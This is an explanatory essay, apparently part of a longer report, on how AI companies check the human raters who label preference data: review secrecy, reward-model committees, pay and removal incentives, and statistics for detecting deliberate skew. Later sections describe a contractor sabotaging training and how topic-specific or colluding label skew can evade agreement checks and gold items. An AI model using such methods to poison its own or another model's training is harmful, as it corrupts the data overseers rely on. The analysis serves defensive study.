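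One rater, who joined GlobalLogic in spring 2024 and spoke anonymously, said that other raters received the same cases after she submitted her ratings. When the ratings didn't match, the raters held a "consensus meeting" to clarify the difference. In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers".

The Guardian spoke to ten current and former employees but quotes only this worker on the meetings, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. It is therefore unclear whether bullying was common or whether she had encountered a few unpleasant colleagues. Casilli told the newspaper that people with more "cultural capital" or stronger motivation may sway a group's decision. The article also reports that researchers think such collaboration can improve accuracy.

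Working conditions may have made it easier for raters to give in. Another GlobalLogic rater said that her time limit for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, and a rater who is short of time has a reason to end an argument. The rater who described the meetings also said that guidelines changed too quickly to enforce consistently. If two raters have learned different versions of a rule, they should look up the current one, but they could easily settle on whichever version the more confident rater remembers.

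Google said in a statement that the ratings are one of many pieces of data that help it measure how well its systems work, but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a label changed under pressure would distort Google's measurements but not its training data. The statement doesn't rule out an indirect effect. Ratings can affect a product if a company uses them to decide which version of a model to release, even if it never trains on them.

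### Review without reasons

Unlike raters in a consensus meeting, contractors who work on OpenAI's models don't always hear the other side's argument when their work is reviewed. Cox obtained an internal document with instructions for people who review other contractors' work, including guidance on catching contractors who use AI.

The document bars reviewers from using GPTZero or any other AI-detection tool, because it considers such tools unreliable, and from using AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. Reviewers should judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". The document also instructs them, "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI", since people who know what signs reviewers look for can hide those signs more easily.

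The contractors who spoke to Cox said that reviewers look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI (such as too many em dashes) and work that arrives very quickly. Raters who learned which of these signs had exposed them could easily avoid those signs, for example by deleting the dashes or waiting ten minutes before submitting, so the secrecy has a sensible purpose. Judging several signs together should also produce fewer mistakes than relying on one.

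But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose one rater in ten uses AI, and reviewers flag 80% of those who do and 5% of those who don't. Of every 1,000 raters, they flag 80 who used AI and 45 who didn't, so more than a third of the flagged raters are innocent. An innocent rater might work fast because they know the subject well, or might use dashes out of habit. They could explain this if they knew what they were accused of. One contractor shared what they presented as their termination letter, which referred only to issues with the "authenticity" of their work. This contractor admitted using AI, but an innocent person would have trouble answering such a letter.

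Withholding reasons also keeps raters from learning. A contractor who thinks the ban covers chatbots but not grammar checkers has misunderstood the rule, and could follow it after one sentence of explanation. By contrast, when Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters, they immediately told them, for some comparisons, which summary the researchers had chosen and why.

The reviewers get little feedback either. Contractors post suspicious examples in Slack channels and ask whether they are AI, and one told Cox, "Usually the answer is yes." This may be right, but asking the question that way encourages a yes, and agreement among colleagues doesn't confirm that AI was used. Mercor, which hires some of the contractors, said that it immediately removes experts once it has confirmed that they used AI, but its statement doesn't explain how it confirms this. The company could measure its reviewers'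 accuracy by giving them samples it knows were written by people or by AI tools.

A company could offer an appeal without revealing the clues. A second reviewer could examine the work without knowing that anyone had flagged it, or could ask the rater to talk through a few recent comparisons in a call. A rater who had read the responses should usually be able to explain their choices. In the deterrence condition, such an appeal would lower f, the chance that an honest rater is removed, without lowering q much.

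### Committees of reward models

Companies are also automating reviews. Deccan Herald, citing WIRED, reported that internal GlobalLogic documents showed the company was developing AI tools that could rate chatbot responses. Researchers have tested a related method on public data, using several reward models to check human labels.

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used eight of the best reward models on a public leaderboard to check the labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model agrees with a label if it scores the response that the rater chose higher than the other one.

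| Reward models that agree with the label | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Over 25% of the labels thus had low or no agreement with the committee. Yeh and colleagues take this to imply "a high degree of unreliability", but the committee's models could also be wrong. The researchers had three people re-judge 40 comparisons from each of the four groups. The three could also answer that both responses were good or both bad, and had to explain their choices.

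Some of the original labels were plainly mistaken. In one comparison, a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas. The rater preferred a response that suggested talking with the dog and letting it say what it needs over one that suggested a dog bed and toys, and no reward model agreed with that choice.

When no reward model agreed with the original label and the new majority also rejected it, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of the cases to mislabelling. In the rest, the question was subjective, the raters applied different standards, or both responses were bad. Unanimous rejection by the reward models is therefore decent evidence of a mistake. But this group is only 7.1% of the data, so even if the 64% held for all of it, its clear mistakes would make up less than 5% of the dataset. The 64% is also very rough, since it comes from at most 40 comparisons.

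By contrast, when the three new raters disagreed among themselves, Yeh and colleagues attributed only 2% of cases to mislabelling and 94% to subjective questions or differing standards. A company that treats every disagreement with a committee as an error would delete many labels that differ for these reasons.

The eight models' votes are also not fully independent. Reward models often learn from the same public datasets, such as UltraFeedback, so all eight may share a bias and reject the same honest minority labels. The three people could also report that both responses were bad, an option the reward models lack. This probably explains some of the low agreement on harmlessness, where the new raters often found both responses bad.

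### Deleting or flipping the labels that models reject

A company that uses a committee must then choose whether to delete a rejected label or replace it with the committee's answer. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested both options in a comparison of 13 ways to clean preference data. In one method, a committee of six reward models flagged a label if more than half of them gave a higher score to the response that the label marked as worse. The researchers trained the same small language model on each version of four datasets and had another reward model score its responses. Higher scores in the table are better, but scores from different datasets are not comparable.

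| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged comparisons deleted | Flagged labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Deleting the flagged comparisons improved the score on every dataset, while flipping their labels made it worse than no cleaning on three of the four. This suggests that many of the flagged labels weren't simple mistakes. If they all had been, flipping should have worked at least as well as deleting, because it would have corrected the labels and kept the comparisons.

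Yeh and Li looked at 50 flagged comparisons from HelpSteer2 to find out why they had been flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. The responses were generic or invented, so neither label would have taught the model much. Some of the other flagged labels were correct. Sending flagged comparisons to a person would presumably work better than either automatic rule, because a person can tell a useless prompt from a wrong label.

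The benefit also depended on the dataset. When Yeh and Li trained four other language models, deleting flagged comparisons always raised the score on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF. On HelpSteer2, it lowered the score for three of the four. Nvidia and its contractor had already discarded about half of the annotations for that dataset, so few bad labels may have remained.

These scores are somewhat circular because a reward model graded the results of cleaning by other reward models, so the gains could partly reflect preferences that reward models share. Yeh and Li kept the grading model out of the committee and also used GPT-4o as a judge. On a sample of 50 comparisons, GPT-4o's judgments agreed well with people's. But they acknowledge that without known right answers, they can't measure how many of the flagged labels were fine. A rater removed because of such flags would have the same difficulty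 proving that they had reported honestly.

### When people see the model's answer first

Some projects combine human and automated review by letting people consult models while they work. The raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* could use a search engine and leading chatbots. For pairs that the project classed as objective, language models checked the answers in batches beforehand. The raters generally still read the responses, but they worked much faster because they no longer had to question a chatbot about each one. If a rater couldn't decide between two responses, the project discarded the pair.

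This division of labour makes sense for questions with checkable answers, such as calculations. On subjective questions, the model's answer can influence the person checking it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 online raters.

In the main part of the experiment, the raters read 200 excerpts from community discussions about COVID-19 in New York and marked the themes in each, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked unaided, and others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

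Without suggestions, a majority of the five raters chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them. The share chosen by all five raters rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the labels were already highlighted. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent these increases.

A company that looked only at agreement would conclude that its raters had become much more reliable. GPT-4 would also seem to have improved, even though its labels were the same. When Schroeder and colleagues graded it against the unaided raters, it scored 0.47 on a standard accuracy measure. It scored 0.79 against the raters who had seen its suggestions.

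Some of the change could be real improvement. The raters in *WhoSaidIt* missed many labels they should have applied, and a suggestion may remind people of a theme they would have overlooked. The raters who saw suggestions also did not simply click through, since they took no less time than the others and failed about as many of the questions that tested whether they understood the task. But the change was sometimes very large. One theme was people basing vaccine decisions on data. Unaided majorities found it in four excerpts, and majorities who had seen GPT-4's list found it in 19. Without a trusted set of answers, nobody can tell how many of the extra 15 are correct.

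A company can avoid much of this problem by recording the rater's own label before showing the model's. If the two differ, the rater can reconsider and give a reason, and the company keeps the rater's first and final labels. It can then see how often raters change their answers, and whether they do so even on questions where the model is no more likely to be right than they are.

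## Screening, removal and pay as incentives for raters

Gold items, repeats and reviews only produce information about raters. To influence raters' behaviour, a company has to use that information to decide whom to hire, what to pay them and whom to remove.

### How OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors came from Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Some users' prompts dealt with controversial subjects, so the researchers wanted raters who could recognize harmful outputs and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. They assessed candidates in four ways:

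- Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could cause strong negative feelings. The researchers measured how often these flags matched their own.
- Candidates ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers measured agreement with their own rankings.
- Candidates wrote responses to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and this question helped it cover a wide range of areas.

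The cut-offs were 75% agreement on flags and on rankings, and an average score of 6 for the written responses. The researchers treated these cut-offs as "soft" and made the final choice subjectively.

A 75% cut-off on rankings is high. In OpenAI's earlier summarization project, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. A candidate who agreed with them at that rate would have a little more than a one-in-three chance of reaching 75% on a test of 50 comparisons. The tasks were different, but the screen probably turned away some careful people with different tastes.

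OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same sources without screening them, and used them only to evaluate the finished models. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters.

The result provides no evidence that screening made the raters more consistent. It also does not show that screening makes raters worse, since the two groups may have judged different comparisons, and people can agree because they share a shortcut, such as choosing the longer response.

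The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. This is reassuring about the model but only weakly tests whether the two groups had the same tastes, because the largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Differences in taste would show up mainly on closer or more controversial pairs. Ouyang and colleagues say that inputs on which people disagree need more study.

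*The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a study of people who commission data work, describes entry requirements and trial tasks as proxies for good data that are also meant to filter out "bad actors". Trial tasks measure ability better than honesty. Candidates know they are being tested, so someone who plans to click through the real work without reading it will still read the trial items. Someone who plans to skew labels on one topic can answer every trial item sincerely.

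### A bonus for passing the checks

After hiring, the company needs to give raters a reason to keep working carefully. Economists study this kind of problem with a principal-agent model, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work it cannot fully observe. In Liu and colleagues' version, the company is the principal and the rater is the agent:

1. The company announces how many items it will check (n), how many must pass, the base pay and the bonus for reaching the pass mark.
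2. The rater, knowing these terms, chooses an effort rate η, the share of items to judge carefully. More effort costs the rater more time.
3. The company checks n items. Each one passes with probability (1 + cη)/2.
4. The company pays the bonus if enough items pass.

The number c measures how informative a check is. For repeated items, c is 1 − δ, where δ measures how much a careful rater's honest answers vary between repeats. For an expert's check, c is c̄, which depends on how clear the pairs are to the rater and the expert.

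Suppose c is 0.9, so a fully careful rater passes 95% of checks and a rater who skips a fifth of the items passes 86%. The company sets the pass mark at about 86% and offers a bonus of $150 a week. Judging every item takes time that the rater values at $100, and skipping 1% of the items saves $1. The rater then chooses the η that maximizes

150 × (probability of passing) − 100η

| Items checked | Pass mark | Effort the rater chooses | Chance of missing the bonus |
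|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 98% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 86 | 93% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 860 | 86% | 0.5% |

With a fixed pass mark, more checking makes this rater less careful. When the company checks only 20 items, a good rater can fail through bad luck, so the rater has reason to work hard and leave a margin for error. When it checks 1,000, luck matters much less and a smaller margin is enough. In their paper on gold items, Liu and colleagues prove more generally that the rater's effort approaches the pass mark as the number of checked items grows.

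The company can respond by raising the pass mark. With 1,000 checks, a mark of about 895 would bring this rater's effort back to 93%. But to choose the right mark, the company needs to know roughly how burdensome the rater finds the effort, and raters whose time is worth more will put in less.

### Pass/fail bonuses and proportional pay

If the company could observe effort directly, it would specify the effort it wanted and pay the rater just enough to accept. Because it sees only n checks, it does somewhat worse. Liu and colleagues calculate how fast this shortfall shrinks as n increases:

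| Type of pay | Shortfall shrinks in proportion to | Effect of going from 100 checks to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for reaching a pass mark | 1/√(n log n) | Falls to about a fourteenth |
| Pay that rises in a straight line with the share of checks passed | 1/n | Falls to a hundredth |

They also prove that no other kind of contract can improve on the 1/n rate.

The shortfall arises mostly because the company has to pay raters more on average to make up for the risk of losing a bonus through bad luck. One unlucky item can cost a rater the full $150 under a pass/fail bonus, but a few dollars at most under linear pay. Linear pay also has no pass mark for the rater to aim at, since every skipped item lowers expected pay by the same amount.

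The 1/√(n log n) rate depends on the rater being able to choose any level of effort. Frick and colleagues found earlier that the shortfall from a pass/fail bonus shrinks exponentially if the rater has only a few levels to choose from, such as careful or careless. Liu and colleagues argue that a continuous choice is more realistic, which seems right because a rater can always read one fewer item.

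These results concern rates, so they don't show which contract is better for a particular small n. Liu and colleagues illustrated them with simulations, using formulas they chose for the cost of effort and the value of money, and paid nobody under either contract.

The quality of the checks matters under either contract. For an extra percentage point of effort to be worth $1 to the rater, linear pay must rise by $2/c for each extra percentage point of checks passed. If c is 0.9, that is $2.22, and with 100 checks a fully careful rater's weekly pay typically varies by about $5 through luck. If c is 0.2, as in the earlier example of an expert checking contested pairs, pay must rise by $10 a point, and the typical variation is about $49. A company with the less informative checks would need roughly 100 times as many to get the same shortfall.

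If raters cared only about average pay, linear pay would work perfectly even with a single checked item. But few people would accept a week's wages that depended so heavily on one comparison.

### What the model leaves out

This model assumes that raters care only about money and effort. A rater who also wants to influence the AI model may be willing to give up some pay, and under linear pay the loss is very small. Suppose that, under the contract above with c = 0.9, a careful rater reverses 20 of 1,000 labels, all on one topic. Even if the company checks a random sample of all the rater's work, the expected pass rate falls only from 95% to 93.2%. The rater loses about $4 a week, or 20 cents for each reversed label.

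The model also assumes that the checks are equally fair to all raters, since c is the same for everyone. In the earlier example, the rater who prefers short answers faces 20 gold items, four of which reward detail. This rater passes 77% of the items on average, while an equally careful colleague passes 95%. At $2.22 a percentage point, the rater loses $40 a week for honestly disagreeing with the company.

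On pairs where the rater's tastes are the opposite of the expert's, c is negative and the contract rewards carelessness. It also rewards a rater who learns the expert's tastes and copies them. (Some methods base pay on other raters' answers instead of an expert's, but they need further assumptions to avoid the same problem.)

The model covers one contract at a time. Many raters hope to keep working for the same company, so the company can also use the threat of removal as an incentive.

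### Dismissals for using AI

Raters can be removed for using AI to do their work. One contractor who worked on OpenAI's models told Cox that it is "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". The contractor reported seeing people use AI "all the time" and said companies often dismiss people for it. Two of the three contractors who described these projects said people had lost their work for using AI.

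Two of the contractors in the article worked for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. In its statement, Mercor described its policy of immediate removal and said that its contracts forbid raters to use language models to complete projects and that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse.

These accounts show that the threat is real, but not how well it deters people from using AI. One contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, and some projects had more than ten thousand people, according to an internal document. The chance of being caught cannot be calculated without knowing how many people used AI undetected. If the contractors are right that people use AI all the time, the threat evidently doesn't deter everyone.

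The contractor who admitted using AI said they needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. This person had not set out to damage the model and might have responded to a warning or a less tedious task, but a company that removes raters immediately cannot find out whether either would work.

### Suspensions and appeals

The best available figures on how raters experience these controls come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States. The report is by AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. The union announced it in September 2025 (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025).

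The researchers surveyed 160 workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then distributed it through social media and worker networks. People with grievances were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general. The sample also includes content moderators and writers as well as people who rate AI outputs.

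Of the respondents, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of them received no pay during the suspension. (The text also has "nearly a quarter" for the 31%, so the figure may be wrong.) Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear.

Unclear standards may help the company, because a rater who doesn't know the pass mark can't aim just above it and may work harder to be safe. But if suspensions seem arbitrary, raters will think that careful work offers little protection, and the threat of removal will have little effect even if the company's decisions are accurate.

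One worker at GlobalLogic said the company expected 97% accuracy even though its guidelines didn't cover the range of responses to be rated. If a test of 100 gold items had that pass mark, a careful rater with a 95% chance of getting each item right would pass only about a quarter of the time.

The survey does not measure how many suspensions were mistaken. In the extreme case where everyone suspended was innocent and all the suspensions happened within a year, an honest worker's risk of suspension would be about 3% a month. The true rate in this sample is presumably lower, since some of the suspended workers must have broken the rules.

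Some suspensions look like mistakes. A former worker for Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelance raters, logged in to find their account suspended for violating community guidelines. Support replied with what looked like a template. The worker then sent a farewell to a favourite manager, who got the suspension lifted after three months. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged the account and that there was no other reason for the flag.

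The manager's decision suggests that knowing somebody mattered more than the formal process, though it doesn't prove that the worker was innocent. At the survey's median pay of $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, a worker would lose about $5,700 in three months without work.

Another account from Outlier describes a business expert whose work was marked down by a reviewer without that expertise. According to this worker, managers often avoided a proper appeal because of the work involved and advised people to raise their average by doing more tasks. That may make up for one bad mark, but it doesn't help when a worker's honest judgment differs from the reviewer's on every similar task.

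Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, said the platform never explains suspensions and justifies this as a way to stop scammers. The secrecy of OpenAI's reviewers involves the same trade-off.

### Whether the threat is large enough

The threat of removal deters misreporting if (q − f)L > g, where q is the chance that the company removes a rater who misreports, f is the chance that it removes an honest rater, L is what the rater loses if removed, and g is what the rater gains by misreporting. The survey's pay figures allow a rough calculation.

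Median earnings were $435 a week. Suppose a removed rater needs four weeks to find similar work, so L is $1,740. Suppose also that the company gives the 20-item gold test from earlier every week and removes anyone who scores below 16, and that the rater values time saved by skipping items as much as paid time.

| Rater | Weekly gain (g) | q − f | Expected loss if L is four weeks' pay | Expected loss if L is one week's pay |
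|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | $435 | 0.991 | $1,724 | $431 |
| Skips a fifth of the items | $87 | 0.137 | $238 | $60 |
| Reverses labels on one topic absent from the gold items | Value of the influence, or a bribe | 0 | $0 | $0 |

With four weeks' pay at stake, the threat deters both kinds of careless rater, but only if the company tests often. If it tested only once a month, the rater who skips a fifth of the items would gain about $380 between tests and face an expected loss of only $238.

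Raters who use AI are harder to catch with gold items. If AI saves them nearly all their time, the threat of removal deters them only when q − f is above 25% a week. Raters who use AI anyway may think their chance of being caught is lower than that, or that they have little to lose.

Neither column deters a rater who reverses labels on one topic, so the company has to raise q. If four of the 20 gold items covered the topic, a rater who reversed them would fail the test 49% of the time, an expected loss of about $850 a week. That would discourage a rater with a mild preference, but not one offered a larger bribe.

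But if honest raters disagree with the company's answers on those four items, they fail just as often. The threat then costs them $850 a week for reporting truthfully, and they could avoid that loss by giving the answer the company wants.

Pay rules can also increase g. In the survey, 69% of workers had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those workers said this time was often too short for accurate work. A worker at Telus, another contractor, described having five paid minutes to review a video that could last three hours. If a comparison takes ten minutes to judge properly and the company pays for five at $15 an hour, a careful rater earns $7.50 an hour, while a rater who spends only five minutes earns $15 an hour.

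### Short contracts and new accounts

A rater who expects little future work has little to lose from removal. In the last column of the table, where L is one week's pay, removal no longer deters either careless rater. The one who clicks at random would lose $431 on average and gain $435.

AI training work can end abruptly. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site about people who train AI, describes a Mercor worker under the pseudonym Katya, who had been saving for the first and last months' rent on an apartment. Her project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled.

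Cancelling without notice at least keeps raters from knowing which week is their last and clicking through everything without fear of removal. But raters who have been through one cancellation will expect another, and will value the job less from the start. Careful work also does little to protect their job if they are likely to lose it anyway. One worker in the union survey said that people "were randomly let go" whether they had done a good or bad job.

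L can still be large if a platform offers one project after another. Katya received another offer from Mercor within days and accepted it because the first job had ended so suddenly. Someone in her position would lose much more by being excluded from the platform than by losing a single project. Mercor says in its statement that it removes people who use AI "from the project", which leaves open whether they can join others.

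The threat of removal is also much stronger for some raters than for others, depending on their personal circumstances. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that 55% of workers had at least one other job, which would cushion the loss. Others said they needed remote work because of illness, disability or caring responsibilities, and they might find it much harder to replace. A wrongful removal does the most harm to the raters for whom the threat is strongest.

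A removed rater might also come back under a new account. If this takes a week, L is about one week's pay, even on a project that lasts for years. Entry tests make returning less attractive, particularly when they are unpaid, as they were for 53% of the surveyed workers, but they burden honest newcomers just as much.

Identity checks are a more direct defence against removed raters returning, but they raise privacy concerns. In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, which it announced in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*, the main accusations are that workers had to prove their identity repeatedly, that third parties tracked them, and that Scale AI did not answer their requests for their data. Scale AI says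 it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent. Public evidence is lacking on how often removed raters return, with or without such checks.

When future work is uncertain, a company can rely more on bonuses. A bonus that raters lose if they fail the checks adds to L even if they don't expect another contract. With only one week's pay at stake, deterring the rater who skips a fifth of the items would take a weekly bonus of about $200. But raters have to trust the company to pay it. A worker quoted in the union report recalled a man who lost access to his account with almost $1,000 in it and waited two years to get the account back.

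## How well deliberate skew is detected

In September 2026 a contractor who has worked on models for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. The contractor said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse", but wasn't sure how much difference this made with hundreds of other people rating too.

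This is one anonymous account, and nobody knows how many raters do the same. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on chatbot responses. They write that they cannot estimate even the share of visitors who vote carelessly. Deliberate skew is presumably harder to count, since those who do it have a reason to hide it.

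If the account describes most of the contractor's work, ordinary gold items should have exposed it. Someone who picks the worse response half the time and clicks at random otherwise gets about 25% of clear-cut items right. They would get the 16 correct answers needed to pass the 20-item test less than once in a million attempts. So either the sabotage was occasional, the companies checked very little, or they didn't act on what they found.

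### Reversing every label

A few gold items are enough to catch a rater who reverses every label. If a careful rater gets 95% of gold items right, one who reverses every label gets 5% right. With five items, the careful rater gets at least three right 99.9% of the time, and the reversing rater does so 0.1% of the time.

Checking raters' agreement with colleagues also detects skew if opinion isn't too divided. Where 70% of people prefer the same response, two careful raters agree 58% of the time, while a careful rater and one who reverses every label agree 42% of the time. A company needs about 100 shared items to distinguish the two kinds of rater with a 5% chance of flagging a careful one and a 5% chance of missing one who reverses labels. The Dawid–Skene algorithm can also use the reversed labels.

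If raters' opinions are evenly divided, checking their agreement with each other doesn't detect deliberate skew, but there is also little skew to detect, because reversing a set of choices that splits 50–50 produces another set that splits 50–50.

### Skewing one topic

A rater who reverses labels on a single topic barely changes their overall scores, so the company has to calculate scores for each topic. Suppose a rater labels 20 pairs of responses about one political party and reverses every label. If 90% of people prefer the same response in each pair, an honest rater would agree with a colleague on about 16 of the 20 pairs, while this rater would agree on about four.

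To detect skew on a particular topic, the company first has to sort the items by topic, and it may not think of the right one. It also has to allow for chance. With 1,000 raters and 50 topics there are 50,000 scores to examine, and a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest raters on each topic would produce about 500 false alarms. Gold items on the topic avoid some of these problems, provided the questions have clear answers.

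Zhao and colleagues had four committed computer science students, with clear guidelines and unlimited time, rate responses to open-ended questions such as how to improve education. The students' chance-corrected agreement ranged from about −0.12 to 0.27, depending on the models and the aspect they were rating. Zhao and colleagues conclude that filtering by agreement may not be viable for such questions, because low agreement could come from either bad raters or the subject itself.

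### An 80% lean on an evenly split topic

Suppose each pair on a topic contains one response that favours side A and one that favours side B, and the raters as a group choose each side half the time. One rater chooses A 80% of the time. The probability that this rater agrees with a randomly chosen colleague is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5

All the raters agree with their colleagues 50% of the time. A rater who chose A every time would too, so no agreement threshold could identify them.

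A better test counts how often the rater chooses A. On 50 items, a rater with no lean would choose A 25 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3.54. Choosing it 40 times gives

z = (40 − 25) / 3.54 = 4.2

A rater with no lean would choose A 40 or more times only about once in 84,000 attempts, so running the test on thousands of raters and topics should produce few false positives.

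But an honest rater who sincerely prefers A in 80% of pairs produces the same data:

| Rater | Agreement with a random colleague | Choices of A in 50 items | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with no lean | 50% | 25 | 0 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 25 | 0 |
| Sincerely prefers A in 80% of pairs | 50% | 40 | 4.2 |
| Chooses A in 80% of pairs to influence the model | 50% | 40 | 4.2 |

If 100 of a company's raters sincerely have this lean and five more are faking it, about 95% of the people flagged for it will be honest, because the test flags both kinds equally often. Increasing the data to 200 items raises z to 8.5, which makes the company surer that the rater leans towards A but gives it no more information about why.

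The test can also flag nearly every rater. This would happen if the even split came from half the raters choosing A 80% of the time and the other half choosing B 80% of the time. Each honest rater would then have a z of about +4.2 or −4.2, and only raters who click at random would look neutral.

Labels alone therefore cannot separate deliberate skew from sincere opinion. They can tell a company which raters to look at.

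### Several raters skewing together

Raters who skew their labels in the same direction can evade controls that compare raters with one another, because their labels agree. Gold items and expert checks should catch them on questions with clear answers, since those controls don't depend on other raters' labels.

Random assignment limits the damage that colluding raters can do. If ten raters in a pool of 1,000 are working together and three randomly chosen raters judge each item, the group has a majority on about three items in 10,000. Random assignment gives much less protection in a small specialist pool, such as speakers of a rare language, where the group might make up 30% of the raters and so have a majority on 22% of items.

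The company can also look for clusters of raters who answer alike. On the evenly split topic, ten raters who always choose A agree with one another 100% of the time and with everyone else 50% of the time. Because items are assigned at random, any two of these raters rarely judge the same item, but the company can compare how often each rater chooses A without any shared items.

Ten honest supporters of A would form the same cluster. Honest raters with no strong views might too, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), because stressful or distressing work may shift what raters prefer, and people who work under the same conditions may shift in the same direction. Averaging would not remove such a shift, and agreement checks could miss it because the raters would still agree with one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test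 this hypothesis but present no data showing that it happens. Still, a sudden shared change should not be treated as proof of a conspiracy, since working conditions might cause it, or a supervisor might have issued new instructions.

### Evidence from outside the labels

To tell whether a rater who leans towards A is sincere or dishonest, the company needs evidence that the two kinds of rater would produce at different rates. One source is the gold items described earlier, in which the response favouring A contains an invented quotation. Suppose a sincere supporter of A chooses this bad response 5% of the time and a rater who is deliberately skewing labels chooses it 80% of the time. Each bad choice then multiplies the odds of deliberate skew by 16. If there are five dishonest raters for every 100 sincere ones, one bad choice raises the probability of skew from 5% to 44%, and a second raises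 it to 93%.

A change in the rater's own record is weaker evidence of deliberate skew. If a rater who has shown no lean for six months suddenly develops one, the company has a reason to ask why, but the rater may have changed their mind because of the news. Messages arranging the skew, payments from an interested party or an admission are much stronger evidence, but a company seldom has access to them. The contractor's sabotage became public because they told a journalist about it.

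Raters' written reasons reveal less about their motives than one might expect. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to judge 20 pairs of chatbot responses each. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for a reason presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

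Not all of the other 91% reflected genuine blindness. Some people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness. Even so, people can evidently write a convincing reason for a choice they never made. A rater who skews labels could presumably do the same, and an honest rater who gives a muddled explanation may just not remember. A reason is therefore better evidence that a rater read the responses than that the rater was sincere.

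A company can also estimate which labels changed the reward model the most. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) explores this approach. In one of its experiments, a labeler called Bob agrees with a reference labeler, Alice, on 73% of comparisons. A reviewer could use such estimates to decide which labels to check first, but the company still needs somebody like Alice to judge which changes made the model worse.

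### Random noise and one-sided skew in a reward model

Random errors weaken the preferences a reward model learns, while one-sided skew moves them. Suppose a share p of people prefer the response that favours A. If a share ε (epsilon) of labels get flipped at random, the share of labels for A becomes

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

If a share ε of the labels is flipped at random, the proportion favouring A moves from p towards a half, but stays on the same side of it as long as ε is below 50%. If a share s of the labels always favours A instead, the proportion becomes (1 − s)p + s, which is higher than p for any p below 1.

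| People who prefer A | Labels for A if 10% are flipped at random | Labels for A if 10% always favour A |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 37% |
| 45% | 46% | 50.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 70% | 66% | 73% |

In the second row, the skew gives A a majority it doesn't have among the public. Collecting more labels doesn't remove the skew. On an evenly split topic, the typical sampling error falls from 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 labels to 0.16 with 100,000, but the five-point shift stays.

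Developers can correct for random flips if they know how common they are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for direct preference optimization, the method that trains the AI model on the labels themselves. If L is the usual training loss for a label and L′ is the loss with the label reversed, the corrected loss is

((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction cancels the average effect of the flipped labels. The same correction makes the result slightly less accurate when the skew is one-sided. It would raise the 55% in the table to 56%, because it treats that figure as a stronger preference weakened by flipped labels.

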